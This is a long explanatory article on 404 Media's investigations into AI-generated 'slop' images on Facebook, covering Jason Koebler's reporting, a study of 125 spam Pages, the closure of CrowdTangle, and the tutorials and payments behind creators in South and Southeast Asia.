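# 404 Media's Investigations into AI Slop on Facebook and Who Gets Paid for It

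## How AI-generated images spread on Facebook, and how 404 Media came to cover them

Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox launched 404 Media, a journalist-owned technology news website, in August 2023. That December, Koebler began reporting on the AI-generated pictures spreading across Facebook. The first ones he wrote about were altered copies of real photographs. Stranger ones followed, and the best known was "Shrimp Jesus", which showed Christ fused with a crustacean. In August 2024, Koebler traced many of the pictures to people in South and Southeast Asia and reported that Facebook was paying them.

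"Slop" has become the ordinary word for this material. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) traces it from soft mud in the 1700s to food waste fed to pigs, and later to anything of little value. It defines the current sense as low-quality digital content that people make with AI, usually in quantity. On Facebook, AI slop is low-effort AI-generated content that people post in bulk to attract attention or money. Koebler wrote "AI spam" in his headlines of spring 2024 but had switched to "AI slop" by August.

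### The outlet and its reporter

The four founders came from Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, where Koebler had been editor-in-chief for six years. Vice declared bankruptcy in 2023, and the filings revealed that several executives had collected large bonuses while the company faltered. Cole told Columbia Journalism Review, in *404 Media and the hopes of worker-owned journalism*, that the filings partly inspired the founders to leave. They named their site after the error code that a browser shows when it cannot find a page. In their opening statement, they said they planned to rely on reader subscriptions, with some articles behind a paywall, and to report from inside the online communities they covered. The staff marked the site's third anniversary in September 2026 with two nights of events in New York, as Cole recounted in *We Are Going to Be Okay* (2026).

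Koebler already knew Facebook's rules well when he took an interest in its AI images. In 2018 he and Cox published a long article on how the company moderated content, and he spent two days at its headquarters interviewing staff on the record. In *Facebook Is the Zombie Internet*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, he told the host, Paris Marx, that he had arrived sceptical and left thinking moderation was very hard and Facebook was trying. He then more or less stopped using the site, except to buy things like a couch. By the summer of 2024 he believed the company had largely given up. He compared Facebook to a dead mall, and said he followed it because its decay looked to him like the future of other platforms.

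So the series is the work of a declared critic. Its descriptions of particular posts, Pages and people, often with screenshots, are stronger evidence than the judgments Koebler mixes in about Meta, the company that owns Facebook.

### What the feed shows, and to whom

Most of the AI images came from Facebook Pages, which represent businesses, topics or public figures. Any user can follow a Page, and a Page can change its name and owner without losing its followers. Private individuals have profiles instead, and users can also join groups. A post's engagement is the reactions, comments and shares it receives.

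Users see most posts in the feed, the constantly updating list in the middle of the home page. For years it consisted mainly of posts from their friends, Groups they had joined and Pages they had followed. Facebook has since added more and more posts from other sources, which software chooses by estimating what might interest each user. Meta calls these "unconnected posts".

Meta publishes a quarterly count of what people in the United States see in the Facebook feed, excluding advertisements. Stanford and Georgetown researchers DiResta and Goldstein (2024) used it in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* to show that unconnected posts rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021, when Facebook began publishing the figure, to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. On Meta's *First Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), on 24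 April, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company's AI recommendation system was delivering about 30% of the posts on the Facebook feed, double the share a couple of years before.

The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. Zuckerberg spoke of posts and named no country, whereas the quarterly figures count views in the US. By "AI" he meant the software that selects posts for each user, whoever or whatever made them, so the 30% is not the share of images that were AI-generated. The shift has lasted. In Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), unconnected posts account for 39.0% of US feed views in the first quarter of 2026 and 36.6% in the second.

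Facebook made the change mainly to compete with TikTok, whose "For You" page shows people videos based on what they have watched before, including videos by people they don't follow. DiResta and Goldstein cite a 2022 report by the journalist Alex Heath on an internal Facebook memo outlining a plan to help users find interesting content, whether or not it came from anyone they knew. Facebook also stood to earn more from advertising. Zuckerberg told investors on the April call that better engagement "naturally leads to seeing more ads", and the finance chief, Susan Li, said the recommendation systems were continuing to increase engagement.

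This meant that people posting pictures in bulk could reach far beyond their Page's own followers if strangers reacted to the posts. This was already happening before 404 Media covered it. One of Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views, was a picture of a kitchen from Cafehailee, a Page that had switched from cooking to AI-generated kitchens. DiResta and Goldstein judged the picture to be AI-generated from small faults in the stove knobs and cabinet handles.

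Koebler has suggested two further reasons why AI pictures do well in such a feed. The first is that people can understand a picture of Jesus as a shrimp whatever language they speak, so a post from Thailand or Brazil can be recommended to someone in Ohio. The second is that an image generator can turn one picture into thousands of slightly different ones. Spammers had long reposted old viral photographs, but Koebler thinks that Facebook's software gives less reach to pictures that have already been posted, and it may treat each variation as new. He called the system a black box, and this second reason remains his inference from what he saw going viral.

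### The series, from carved dogs to paid creators

Late in 2023 Koebler saw posts on Threads, another Meta platform, about near-identical AI pictures that kept going viral on Facebook. He went looking for the pictures and found a Facebook group where a couple of hundred people were documenting them. One member, a woman in New Zealand, kept a spreadsheet of every version she had found of a picture of a man kneeling beside a carved wooden dog, and recorded where each had appeared. She was doing the same for pictures of a man who had supposedly built a house out of bread. Koebler says she told him she was very bored and obsessed with working out what was going on.

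His first article, 404 Media's *Facebook Is Being Overrun With Stolen, AI-Generated Images*, was about the carved dogs. It came out on 18 December 2023, according to Know Your Meme's *Facebook AI Posts Epidemic*. The article opens with a man in an outdoor sawmill gazing at a wooden bulldog, with the caption "Made it with my own hands". That post had 1,300 likes and 405 comments, some complimenting the man's talent. In other versions the bulldog was a German Shepherd, or the man had different hair or knelt on the other side of the dog. One version had more than a million likes.

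The fake images were based on a real carving. PetaPixel's *This Same Bizarre AI Image Keeps Getting Shared on Facebook* (2023) reports that Koebler identified the carver as Michael Jones, a professional chainsaw sculptor in Britain, who had posted photographs and videos of his carving of a German Shepherd on Facebook that summer. The spammers had used "image-to-image" generators, which take an existing picture and return a new one with much the same composition but different details. The fakes were plausible because their pose, setting and workmanship all came from a photograph of the real carving.

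In the next article, 404 Media's *'Dogs Will Pass Away'* (8 January 2024), Koebler reported that hackers had stolen the Pages of a California dog rescue, a Florida dance studio and a promoter of metal concerts, renamed them and filled them with AI images. The dog rescue's Page alone had about 750,000 followers, so theft explained how at least some of the Pages had found an audience so quickly.

Shrimp Jesus followed in March. The pictures had been going viral on Facebook for some time before people shared them on other platforms, where viewers were usually bewildered. In 404 Media's *Facebook's Algorithm Is Boosting AI Spam*, published on 19 March, Koebler wrote that they came from hundreds of Pages that posted dozens of times a day and that Facebook's recommendations promoted. Some of these Pages had at first seemed to exist only to collect followers, but their operators had since begun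 sending people to ad-filled websites, or to shops selling cheap goods and outright scams. Koebler drew on an early version of DiResta and Goldstein's study, which matched what he had been seeing for months.

DiResta and Goldstein reproduce a picture similar to the shrimp images, in which crabs worship a Jesus who is himself a crab. The caption, "Made it with my own hands!", is the same one used for the carved dogs, though the crab picture shows nothing handmade. The post received 209,000 reactions and more than 4,000 comments.

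The week after Zuckerberg's April call, Koebler published *Do You Like These AI Images of Dying, Mutilated Children?* in 404 Media. Two readers had told him that Facebook was recommending such pictures to them. Many showed injured or starving children with birthday cakes or misspelt signs asking for likes. One version of a picture of a girl face down in the sea had 267,000 likes.

In May, Koebler wrote an essay calling Facebook a "zombie internet", where bots, people and hijacked accounts mix with little social connection. 404 Media also ran articles that spring on related topics, including AI pornography on Facebook, the spread of the bizarre images to LinkedIn, and AI spam that imitated the viral "All Eyes on Rafah" picture about Palestine. In June, for *Has Facebook Stopped Trying?*, he interviewed academics who had once advised Facebook on moderation and said they no longer heard from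 the company.

The first articles did not establish who was making the images or why. Koebler came much closer to an answer in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, which 404 Media published on 6 August 2024. He reported that Facebook was paying creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for the images, and that they learned the work from YouTube influencers and guides sold on the messaging app Telegram.

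### From altered photographs to fantasies

Over these eight months the pictures changed in a way Koebler had not expected. The early ones could pass for photographs, and he found the originals for a handful of them. Besides the dogs, they showed log cabins, kitchens, nature scenes, and children holding paintings they had supposedly made. Later pictures showed African children beside cars built from plastic bottles, and American soldiers with women who sometimes had three arms. Jesus appeared throughout. The spammers seemed to add him to whatever else was popular at the time, sometimes more than once in the same picture.

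Koebler described this using the word "meta," which he borrowed from video games. A game's meta is the strategy that players currently agree is best, and everyone copies it until somebody finds a better one. On Facebook the meta kept changing. By mid-2024 he was seeing fake science, including mislabeled planets and crowds of blurry people hauling a sea monster out of the ground. Later that year the meta was inspirational pictures of Elon Musk, as Koebler wrote in an article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Elon Musk-Themed A.I. Slop*.

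It is harder to say why the pictures became less believable. Koebler presumed either that people reacted to the images whether or not they looked real, or that the people running the Pages had found that they could go viral without human reactions. Both could be true, and a creator who copied whatever had done well the week before would not need to know which was.

In his May essay for 404 Media, he sorted the images he had seen into two categories, "realistic" and "bizarre". His main example of a realistic image was an unfinished wooden deck, based on a real photograph that a home-improvement website had posted in 2013. An image generator had garbled the lettering, smoothed away the knots in the planks and bent the siding of the house, but at a glance it still looked like a deck. His bizarre example was a picture of Jesus in a wheelchair with one leg amputated, wearing an Uncle Sam hat and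 holding a birthday cake, next to an American soldier with a machine gun.

Koebler sorted the images by eye and gave no written criteria. Some would be hard to place, such as a house shaped like a rooster, which is absurd but could be built. DiResta and Goldstein still made much the same division. They called Shrimp Jesus "(perhaps) obviously an artistic fantasy" and contrasted it with AI pictures of homes, housewares and children's artwork, where comments suggested that many users thought the images were real.

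Koebler thought that the realistic images were fooling real people and that bots were boosting the bizarre ones, while Facebook recommended both to real people. If he was right, the like counts in these stories don't all measure the same thing. A million likes for a carved dog may include many from people who admired the carving. The 209,000 reactions to the crab could have come from people who believed the image was real, people who found it funny, or bots, and it's impossible to tell from the count alone.

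## What observation of feeds, Pages and commenters showed

Koebler looked at what Facebook put in the feed and at commenters' profiles to find out who was behind such counts. By May 2024 he had scanned tens of thousands of viral AI images and studied hundreds of commenters. He had set up two test accounts in addition to the personal account he has had since 2005. He called his conclusions "educated guesses" because Facebook is too large for any one person to survey.

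### The test accounts

On the first test account, Koebler sought out AI-generated pictures, liked some and left comments. Within a few hours, most of what Facebook recommended to him was similar pictures, including Shrimp Jesus, log cabins and celebrities with missing limbs. In 404 Media, he estimated that at least 80% of that feed was AI-generated and said a few likes had been enough to produce it. Until then he had found the pictures by joining groups that tracked them, but now they appeared when he logged in.

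He created the second account while writing his May essay, to see whether anyone would try to hack a user who interacted with AI slop. The first image he saw was an AI-generated log cabin. Six of the first ten posts were AI spam. One of the six showed a starving, mutilated child asking for birthday wishes, and it led to a Page with dozens of similar pictures. Once he began interacting with Pages, strangers sent him friend requests from accounts that mainly shared AI content. He did not think anyone had hacked him.

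The first account is evidence of how strongly Facebook's software responds to a little interest, but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary user sees. The second is a fairer test, but ten posts is a tiny sample, and a new account has no friends or followed Pages to supply other posts. Facebook may also have recognised Koebler's device or connection.

Other people saw the images without looking for them. DiResta and Goldstein noticed more in their own feeds after starting their research, as Koebler's first account would predict, but two colleagues who reviewed the work said Facebook had shown them such images before they began investigating. In Michigan Public's *AI-generated spam is starting to fill social media*, Casey Morris, a lawyer in Virginia, told NPR that she returned to Facebook after a long break and found pictures of Jesus made out of vegetables and a tractor. These reports support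 Koebler's claim that Facebook was pushing the images to people who had not asked for them, but they don't show how many users saw them or how often.

### The carpenters and the silent commenters

The AI-altered picture of an unfinished deck had 1,800 likes and 713 comments when Koebler examined it. Most commenters discussed the carpentry. One explained that the deck did not need its undersized centre joist and the joists should run outwards from the wall instead. Another hoped there was waterproofing behind the board that held the deck to the house, and a third wrote, "Hire a real carpenter to fix this." At least one person noticed that the image was AI-generated and found it scary that so many people were taking the time to critique it.

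Koebler looked at the commenters' profiles. Many said they were contractors or carpenters, and they posted about their children, birthday parties and a recent funeral, with replies from people who appeared to be relatives. He was confident they were real people and that most did not know the deck was fake. He had picked the picture at random from one of thousands of Pages, so he took it as a small sample of something happening all over Facebook.

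Nearly all the comments under an image of Jesus as an amputee in an Uncle Sam hat were "Amen", "Happy birthday" or something similar. The only one Koebler felt sure came from a person in control of their own account was "Same old AI garbage." Across hundreds of bizarre images, he found that few commenters had posted publicly in recent years, and many of those who had posted had only reshared memes and AI pictures. Most commenters listed a location in the Global South, often Thailand, Vietnam, the Philippines, Cambodia, Nigeria or Indonesia.

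Over several months he messaged about 300 of these commenters to ask whether they were real. He could send only 20 or so messages at a time before Facebook blocked him for several hours. He got four replies. One person sent a thumbs-up and then withdrew it, one wrote "ok" and one wrote "your welcome". The fourth, who had commented on the amputee Jesus, told him, "This is my account and this is not fake," and did not answer further questions.

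Some accounts seemed partly human and partly automated. One woman wrote about her job and family only in Greenlandic, while her account commented on AI spam only in English. Another user posted in Greek on their own wall and commented on the spam in Spanish. Koebler theorized that hackers had the passwords to these accounts and were using them to boost posts, while the owners kept using them without noticing.

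### Dead internet or zombie internet

Many people who saw these pictures cited the "dead internet theory". In an interview on The Big Story, a Canadian podcast, Koebler described it as the idea that much online activity is bots and automated spam. Its most extreme believers wonder whether they are the only human left. A more moderate version holds that software produces a great deal of content designed to be promoted by other software, such as search engines and recommendation systems, and that bots then respond to it.

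Koebler accepted that there were many bots on Facebook but thought the theory left out the people involved. People directed the image generators and ran the Pages. Bots and hijacked accounts then liked and commented on the pictures, he argued, and Facebook's software treated this as a sign of interest and recommended the pictures to real users. Some of those users, like the carpenters, responded sincerely, which helped the pictures spread further. Koebler called this mixture of bots and people the zombie internet. He considered it worse than bots talking to bots, because it wasted people's time and left them unsure whom they were talking to.

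He also found that people were losing confidence in real pictures. He told Tech Won't Save Us that when he asked his Facebook friends to send him AI-generated content from their feeds, about a third of those who responded sent things he knew to be real, including art students' videos of their own paintings. Goldstein told him that this loss of trust was more worrying than the success of any one fake image.

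The claim that real people respond to these posts is well supported. Besides the carpenters, there is Katrina McVay, a Michigan woman who told NPR she had to talk her mother out of buying woodwork that did not exist. The evidence for bots is weaker, particularly where Koebler relies on the silence of the 300 commenters.

Facebook puts messages from strangers in a separate requests folder that many users rarely open. It also limited Koebler's sending, which suggests that its systems may have treated his messages as spam. If so, even fewer people would have noticed them. Many of the commenters lived in countries where English is not the main language. Someone who did read the message might reasonably have thought that an unknown American asking "are you real?" was a scammer.

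Koebler answered part of this objection in advance. He has used Facebook to contact sources around the world for years and usually gets a reply, and when he messaged five people who were posting AI spam on LinkedIn, all five responded. But his usual sources often have a reason to talk to a journalist, as did the artists whose work the spammers had copied, while a person who once typed "Amen" under a picture does not. Sending the same message to the carpenters would have been a better comparison, but he does not report doing so. If they had mostly ignored him too, the others' silence would mean very little.

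The short comments are also ambiguous. Captions often asked for birthday wishes, so a sincere reader would write "Happy birthday", and "Amen" is a normal response to a picture of Jesus. Morris read the same kinds of comments and thought they came from people who believed the images were real. The Greenlandic woman may have been bilingual and replied to English posts in English.

Koebler had better evidence from Facebook Groups, where he could see everything a member had posted. Some accounts left the same comment under every image. Others had shared family photographs for years and then abruptly switched to memes and AI pictures, or stopped posting. He did not say how many accounts fit either pattern.

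Koebler's description of a zombie internet requires only a mixture of people, bots and stolen accounts, and he found good evidence of people and at least some evidence of bots and stolen accounts. His narrower claim, that bots were keeping the bizarre images popular, remains unproven. If many of the silent commenters were people, Shrimp Jesus had a much larger human audience than he thought.

### A sample of 125 Pages

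DiResta and Goldstein instead studied the Pages that posted the images. Their peer-reviewed article, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* on 15 August 2024, covers 125 Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images.

The researchers found the Pages in four ways. Spammers tended to copy each other's captions, so the researchers searched for phrases such as "let's encourage him" and looked at who else had used them. They also checked Pages connected to the ones they had found, including those that shared the same posts or that Facebook suggested alongside them. They followed leads from groups of users who looked for AI images, and looked into what Facebook recommended to them.

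They judged by eye whether the images were AI-generated. Some had obvious mistakes, such as a third hand or spectacles that melted into wrinkles. The researchers also looked for long runs of pictures in one style, since a Page might post a few dozen snow carvings, then a few dozen watermelon carvings, then plates of sushi. They sorted the Pages into three categories:

- **Spam:** Pages that posted low-effort content very often, and either used clickbait to send people to outside websites or had gained followers by inauthentic means, such as fake accounts.
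- **Scam:** Pages whose operators had stolen, bought or traded control of them, gave a false name or address, or sold fake products.
- **Other creators:** Pages that frequently posted AI images without saying so, but showed no clear evidence of manipulation.

The article does not give the number of Pages in each category. Many of the spam Pages used the first comment under a picture to link to a content farm, a website of cheaply produced articles surrounded by adverts. On the scam Pages, accounts that appeared to be fake chatted to commenters about buying the object in the picture. Goldstein told NPR that many other Pages had no clear financial motive. He suspected that many of these belonged to creators who had found that AI images attracted an audience.

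In April 2024 the median Page had 81,000 followers. The mean was 146,681 because a few Pages were far larger than the rest. Of the themes the researchers counted, houses and cabins were the most common, on 43 Pages, followed by children on 28 and wood carvings on 19. Although the crab Jesus drew attention elsewhere, only 13 Pages posted AI images of Jesus. Four less outlandish images in the article each had several times as many reactions as the crab Jesus, between 805,000 and 1.4 million.

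Researchers could see a post's engagement, but generally not how many times people had viewed it. The AI-generated kitchen picture was an exception because Meta had listed it among its most viewed posts. It had 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions, or roughly one interaction for every 21 views. That ratio can't be used to estimate views of the other pictures, because Facebook may have shown them to very different audiences.

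Fifty of the Pages had changed their names, and the old name was often about a completely different subject. "Olivia Lily" had been the Page of a church in Georgia, and "Interesting stories" had sold windmills. A name change alone does not prove that a Page was stolen, but in some cases the follower count rose sharply after the change and before the Page had posted anything that could explain the increase.

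The most striking case in the article is "Life Nature". DiResta and Goldstein describe it as a touring band's Page, but according to 404 Media it belonged to Continental Touring, the metal concert promoter whose Page hackers had stolen. It had about 9,400 followers throughout the second half of 2023. It became "Life Nature" on 29 December and gained 328,900 followers between 31 December and 6 January. The second post after the change received more than 32,000 likes and 17,000 comments.

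DiResta told Koebler that some Pages gained 80,000 followers overnight, and that this was "100 percent a click farm", meaning a business that sells fake followers, likes or comments. A click farm is a plausible explanation for Life Nature too. A sudden jump in followers is much stronger evidence of fake activity than unanswered messages, but it isn't conclusive, because merging two Pages could also produce one. Koebler had wondered whether the thieves who stole the dog rescue's Page had done this. Bought followers also don't rule out a real audience, since a Page's owner may buy them to make the Page look popular to other people.

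DiResta and Goldstein acknowledge that they were more likely to catch careless operators than those who removed faulty images or mixed them with real photographs, and that the captions in their sample were overwhelmingly in English. Their March draft warned that judging images by eye could produce false positives. They did not interview anyone who ran the Pages, so they could only infer motives from the posts. Their figures also cannot show how common AI images were on Facebook as a whole, because they chose Pages that posted such images.

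The study is also not fully independent of Koebler's reporting. He had already found some of the Pages that the researchers examined, including Life Nature, which a Facebook user named Catherine Hall had sent him. The study cites his December 2023 story to support its claim that many users did not realise the images were fake, and Koebler cited the researchers in his May essay. Where the two agree, they are sometimes describing the same Pages. The study mainly added the Pages' histories, which Koebler could not have reconstructed by scrolling.

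### CrowdTangle and its closure

Those histories came from CrowdTangle, a free Meta tool for searching public posts and charting how Pages had grown. It mainly covered Pages and groups with more than 25,000 followers (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *Post-Post-API Age*). Since DiResta and Goldstein used it to search for captions, they may have missed many small Pages, and the median of 81,000 followers may be too high for AI slop Pages in general.

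Meta shut CrowdTangle down on 14 August 2024, the day before the study came out. Its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, called it a "degrading tool" that could not measure how many people saw a post, according to CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024). His criticism was fair, and it also applies to the like counts in this story. But CrowdTangle had also embarrassed Meta in 2020, when a New York Times reporter used it to publish daily lists of the best-performing links on Facebook, which right-wing commentators regularly dominated.

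The Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, lets researchers see view counts and read comments, both of which would have helped to establish who was looking at Shrimp Jesus. However, CJR found that researchers could not track a post's performance over time and faced restrictions on exporting data. Tens of thousands of people had used CrowdTangle, but Meta had reportedly admitted only several hundred researchers to the library by August 2024, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*. Journalists could apply only if they worked for a non-profit newsroom or with a research institution, which ruled out most of the reporters who might have followed up Koebler's work.

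CrowdTangle's closure interrupted other research. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes a large collection of social media posts whose Facebook data end on 14 August 2024, because the team could not build an alternative in time. The team kept collecting posts from other platforms and planned to fill the gap later. DiResta and Goldstein's evidence is now hard to check. CrowdTangle's terms prevented them from publishing their full dataset, so they printed screenshots, and other researchers can no longer use the tool to repeat their searches.

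Even researchers with access to Meta's data may not see what users see. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) found that Meta's research tools made available only about half of the posts that test accounts received in Instagram's Explore feed. The audit did not cover Facebook. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was failing in its legal duty to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding. The listed commitments deal with users' reports and complaints, and none concerns researchers' access to data (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

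## What the creators' tutorials, tools and earnings showed

Koebler found the people behind many of the pictures by watching the tutorials they made for each other. In his August 2024 article for 404 Media, he described a community of YouTube influencers, many of them in India, who taught viewers to go viral on Facebook with AI images. He found hundreds of their videos, many with hundreds of thousands or millions of views.

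The article opens with Gyan Abhishek, a tutor with more than 100,000 subscribers, scrolling through other people's Facebook Pages on a giant touch screen. One is "Anita Kumari", which has 112,000 followers and posts little besides AI-generated pictures of disasters, starving children and emaciated adults. Abhishek stops at a picture of hundreds of bugs eating a skeletal old man. He says in Hindi that Indian viewers are very emotional and that they like, comment on and share pictures like this. He tells his audience to start a similar Page and make money from the "performance bonus". Facebook paid this bonus for popular posts in 2024, by invitation only, and 404 Media calls it the Creator Bonus Program.

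He then turns to "Dream Home", a Page with 113,000 followers that shows wood carvings, poor Black children, and houses shaped like roosters, giraffes and hummingbirds. He is most impressed that its traffic comes from abroad, mainly from the US. He points to a giant mushroom house and explains that the more unusual the picture, the more engagement it gets.

Abhishek assumed, when discussing "Anita Kumari", that ordinary Indians would react to a picture of a dying man. He offered no data, but a real audience in poorer countries would be a simpler explanation than bots for at least some of the commenters who didn't reply to Koebler's messages.

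### From prompt to payment

Beginners started by finding a successful Page to copy, which was the purpose of Abhishek's tour. They then needed a prompt, the written description that an image generator turns into a picture. Prompts circulated in WhatsApp groups and Telegram channels. Koebler watched tutors copy Hindi prompts from WhatsApp, translate them into English with Google Translate and paste them into Microsoft's free Image Creator. He concluded that most of the previous year's bizarre images came from Image Creator.

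Abhishek's video showed Ideogram, another generator with a free plan, and he suggested starting with the words "poor people thin body". Another tutorial gave a prompt for a woman on her 104th birthday, with a cake and "realistic family realistic jesus celebrating with her". Jesus, birthdays and cakes appeared together so often on Facebook partly because people were sharing the same instructions.

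Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era*, a detailed summary of Koebler's findings, describes creators in Pakistan, India, Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia who posted dozens of images a day. Some worked by hand on their phones. Others ran several accounts and posted hundreds of images a day using software such as FewFeed, which collects material from Facebook and automates posting. Some also disguised links as ordinary pictures to get past Facebook's spam detection.

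If a Page posted consistently, Facebook might invite it into the bonus program. After that, one picture might earn a few cents and another several hundred dollars.

Because creators needed an invitation, established Pages were valuable in themselves. A BBC investigation in August 2025 found creators advising each other to impersonate other organisations until a Page had enough of an audience to qualify for payment. One Page, "90's History", had previously used the name of the Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office. Creators also wrote publicly about selling and renting Pages to newcomers. This trade probably motivated some of the thefts and name changes that Koebler, DiResta and Goldstein had documented, since a buyer could skip the unpaid months of building a following.

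### Who paid, and for what

People could make money from the pictures in three ways, and one person could use all three. Facebook paid bonuses directly to Pages it had invited. Spam Pages of the kind DiResta and Goldstein studied sent people to content farms, which earned money from adverts. Tutors earned a share of the advertising revenue from their YouTube videos and sold courses and prompts on YouTube, WhatsApp and Telegram. Other people sold guides on Fiverr and Gumroad, two online marketplaces.

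Meta's role depends on the source of income. It pays creators for their pictures through bonuses, while content farms use Meta's audience to earn money from advertisers elsewhere. Tutors can make money even if none of their students ever do.

American viewers were more profitable for creators because a picture costs the same to make for any audience, but advertisers pay more to reach people in rich countries. This raises the CPM, or advertising revenue per 1,000 views, so Abhishek told his audience that a Page with US traffic could earn more from fewer views. Fazal Rahman, a Pakistani creator who spoke to the BBC, estimated that a Western view was worth eight times as much as an Asian one.

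Low local wages made the payments more attractive. On a podcast that Koebler found, a creator opened his earnings page and showed that he had earned $431 from a picture of a train made of leaves. The interviewer remarked that people didn't make that much in a month. 404 Media verified that people in countries like India could earn significant sums if they went viral consistently.

### Working out the earnings

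A typical picture's earnings are much harder to determine. Abhishek said that the picture of the old man had received 700 likes in two to four hours and "must have earned $100". He then gave Facebook's rate as $100 per 1,000 likes, and at that rate the picture would have earned $70.

Even $70 was probably far too high. Tangermann reports in *Investigation Finds Actual Source of All That AI Slop on Facebook* that Carry Techmind, a YouTuber with 376,000 subscribers, gave a rate of $3 to $10 per 1,000 likes. At that rate, the picture of the old man would have earned between $2.10 and $7. Koebler had seen various creators' payment pages, and he thought Abhishek's figure was greatly exaggerated.

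To earn what it did, the leaf train would have needed about 4,300 likes at Abhishek's rate, or between 43,000 and 144,000 at Techmind's. Even the larger numbers are believable, since several pictures in DiResta and Goldstein's study had more than 800,000 reactions.

If Abhishek was right that American traffic pays more, no fixed price per like can be right. Meta publishes no payment formula. The tutors had a reason to exaggerate because they were selling the hope of an income, and a creator choosing a picture to show on a podcast would naturally pick one that had done well. But the work could be worthwhile even at Techmind's rates. One picture a day with 700 likes would bring in $63 to $210 a month.

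The journalist Dexter Thomas met the same uncertainty on Instagram, which Meta also owns. In a piece that 404 Media republished in 2025, he followed FutureRiderUS, a Russian-run account that posted AI videos of firefighters rescuing animals during the Los Angeles fires that January. Seven videos from about 24 hours drew roughly 94 million views. Influencers told Thomas that Instagram was paying around $100 to $120 per million views, which would come to $9,400 to $11,300. He wrote only that the videos were likely worth "thousands of dollars".

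FutureRiderUS also sold a $19.99 course promising "Earn $5000 a Month", and advertised it by claiming 285 million views in one month. At the influencers' rates, those views would have been worth at least $28,500. The seller may have picked $5,000 as a figure beginners would believe, or the account may have earned much less per view than Thomas's sources did.

Thomas bought the course, which consisted of a ten-page document, clearly written by ChatGPT, and a phone screen recording of someone going from prompt to upload in seven minutes. Its advice, which was available for free elsewhere, was to find out what was already popular, generate something similar, add music and post several times a day.

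Such guides are still on sale. Aremu (2026) charges at least $19.99 for an "AI-powered" system in *How I Monetize Facebook By Posting 50 Times a Day*. The subtitle lists 52 million views and more than 193,000 followers as credentials, but no income figure.

### Koebler's own slop Page

Koebler also tried the work himself. He bought guides on Gumroad and Fiverr, paid for FewFeed, and ran a Page using prompts from the tutorials. He wrote that he knew the methods worked because he had used them to flood Facebook with AI slop. But Simon Willison, a programmer who subscribed to 404 Media to read the article, described the Page as unsuccessful.

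Koebler showed that a beginner could use the methods to make and post a great many pictures, but not that a beginner could find an audience or get paid. One failed Page doesn't show that beginners couldn't do so, because creators often ran several Pages and expected most of their posts to earn next to nothing.

Koebler later based a general account of slop on that expectation. In 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms*, published in March 2025, he compared slop to a hacker's attempt to guess a four-digit PIN by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on. The method is inefficient, but each guess takes almost no effort and only one has to be right. The article opens with a video, which had 362 million views, of a creature that turns into a spider and then a giraffe in a shopping mall. According to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *You Are Just a Guest on Meta’s A.I.-Filled Platforms*,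 Koebler said that brute force was both his own description of slop and the "stated strategy" of the people getting rich from it.

The comparison explains why creators post so much and care so little about any one picture, but it leaves out how much they learn from a success. FutureRiderUS started with firefighters holding baby animals, and when views fell it tried animals fleeing on their own. It then posted a video about Gaza, which had fewer than 10,000 views after nearly a day, and a few hours later posted a bear eating honey.

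Koebler also argued that the intended audience for slop was algorithms, not people, which seems overstated. As he explained in a follow-up article, the algorithms promote a video because people stop to look at it, comment on it or send it to a friend. Many do so out of horror or confusion, so views are poor evidence that anyone wanted to see the video, but creators still need people to react.

### From dream homes to politics

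A creator who earns more from American viewers has good reason to post about American subjects. In August 2024, one spammer told Koebler that he planned to move into "American news". Koebler reported in 404 Media's *Absurd AI Slop About How Elon Musk Will Fix America Is Megaviral* that, by that autumn's presidential election, inspirational AI pictures of Musk were among the most popular posts on Facebook. One, posted by a Page called "Easy Recipes", showed Musk in front of a tiny house, holding a key marked "TSSLA". The house was priced at $6,789 in the caption and $6,999 on the tag in the picture. The post had 5,800 likes, and commenters thanked Musk for ending homelessness.

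Pixel Envy quotes Koebler's observation that one Indian tutor's YouTube channel was by then full of lessons for "USA CHANNELS". Koebler thought real people, not bots, were probably spreading the Musk posts. With CrowdTangle gone, he could not measure how many there were.

Martin Degeling, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, said in CP24's *Incredibly offensive Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025) that creators who wanted emotional reactions had to "constantly switch topics". By the summer of 2025, some had turned to the Holocaust. In a tutorial the BBC watched, a creator asked a chatbot for important historical events to post about, and the list included the Holocaust. Rahman said he did not make such images, and he had not known what the word "Holocaust" meant when the BBC first asked him.

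British politics was profitable too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, traced 89 Pages and 39 groups to a network in Sri Lanka. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) reports that they had a combined audience of 1.6 million and that more than 90% of them carried material about migration, most of it hostile. The researchers linked the network to an online academy whose videos taught that political subjects went viral fastest. The academy's owner, Geeth Sooriyapura, claims to have earned $300,000 from Facebook Pages, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*. He also teaches pupils to make their Pages look British, as the climate news site DeSmog reported in *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026).

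A Pakistani creator described the same trade in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026). He ran "Britain Today", a Facebook Page with 192,000 followers that called for Britain to deport all Muslims. He also ran other accounts where he shared verses from the Quran. He had paid other creators for lessons and now taught pupils of his own, which he said he did for free. He told the reporters that his English was too poor to understand the posts. They doubted this because the pictures alone made the message fairly clear.

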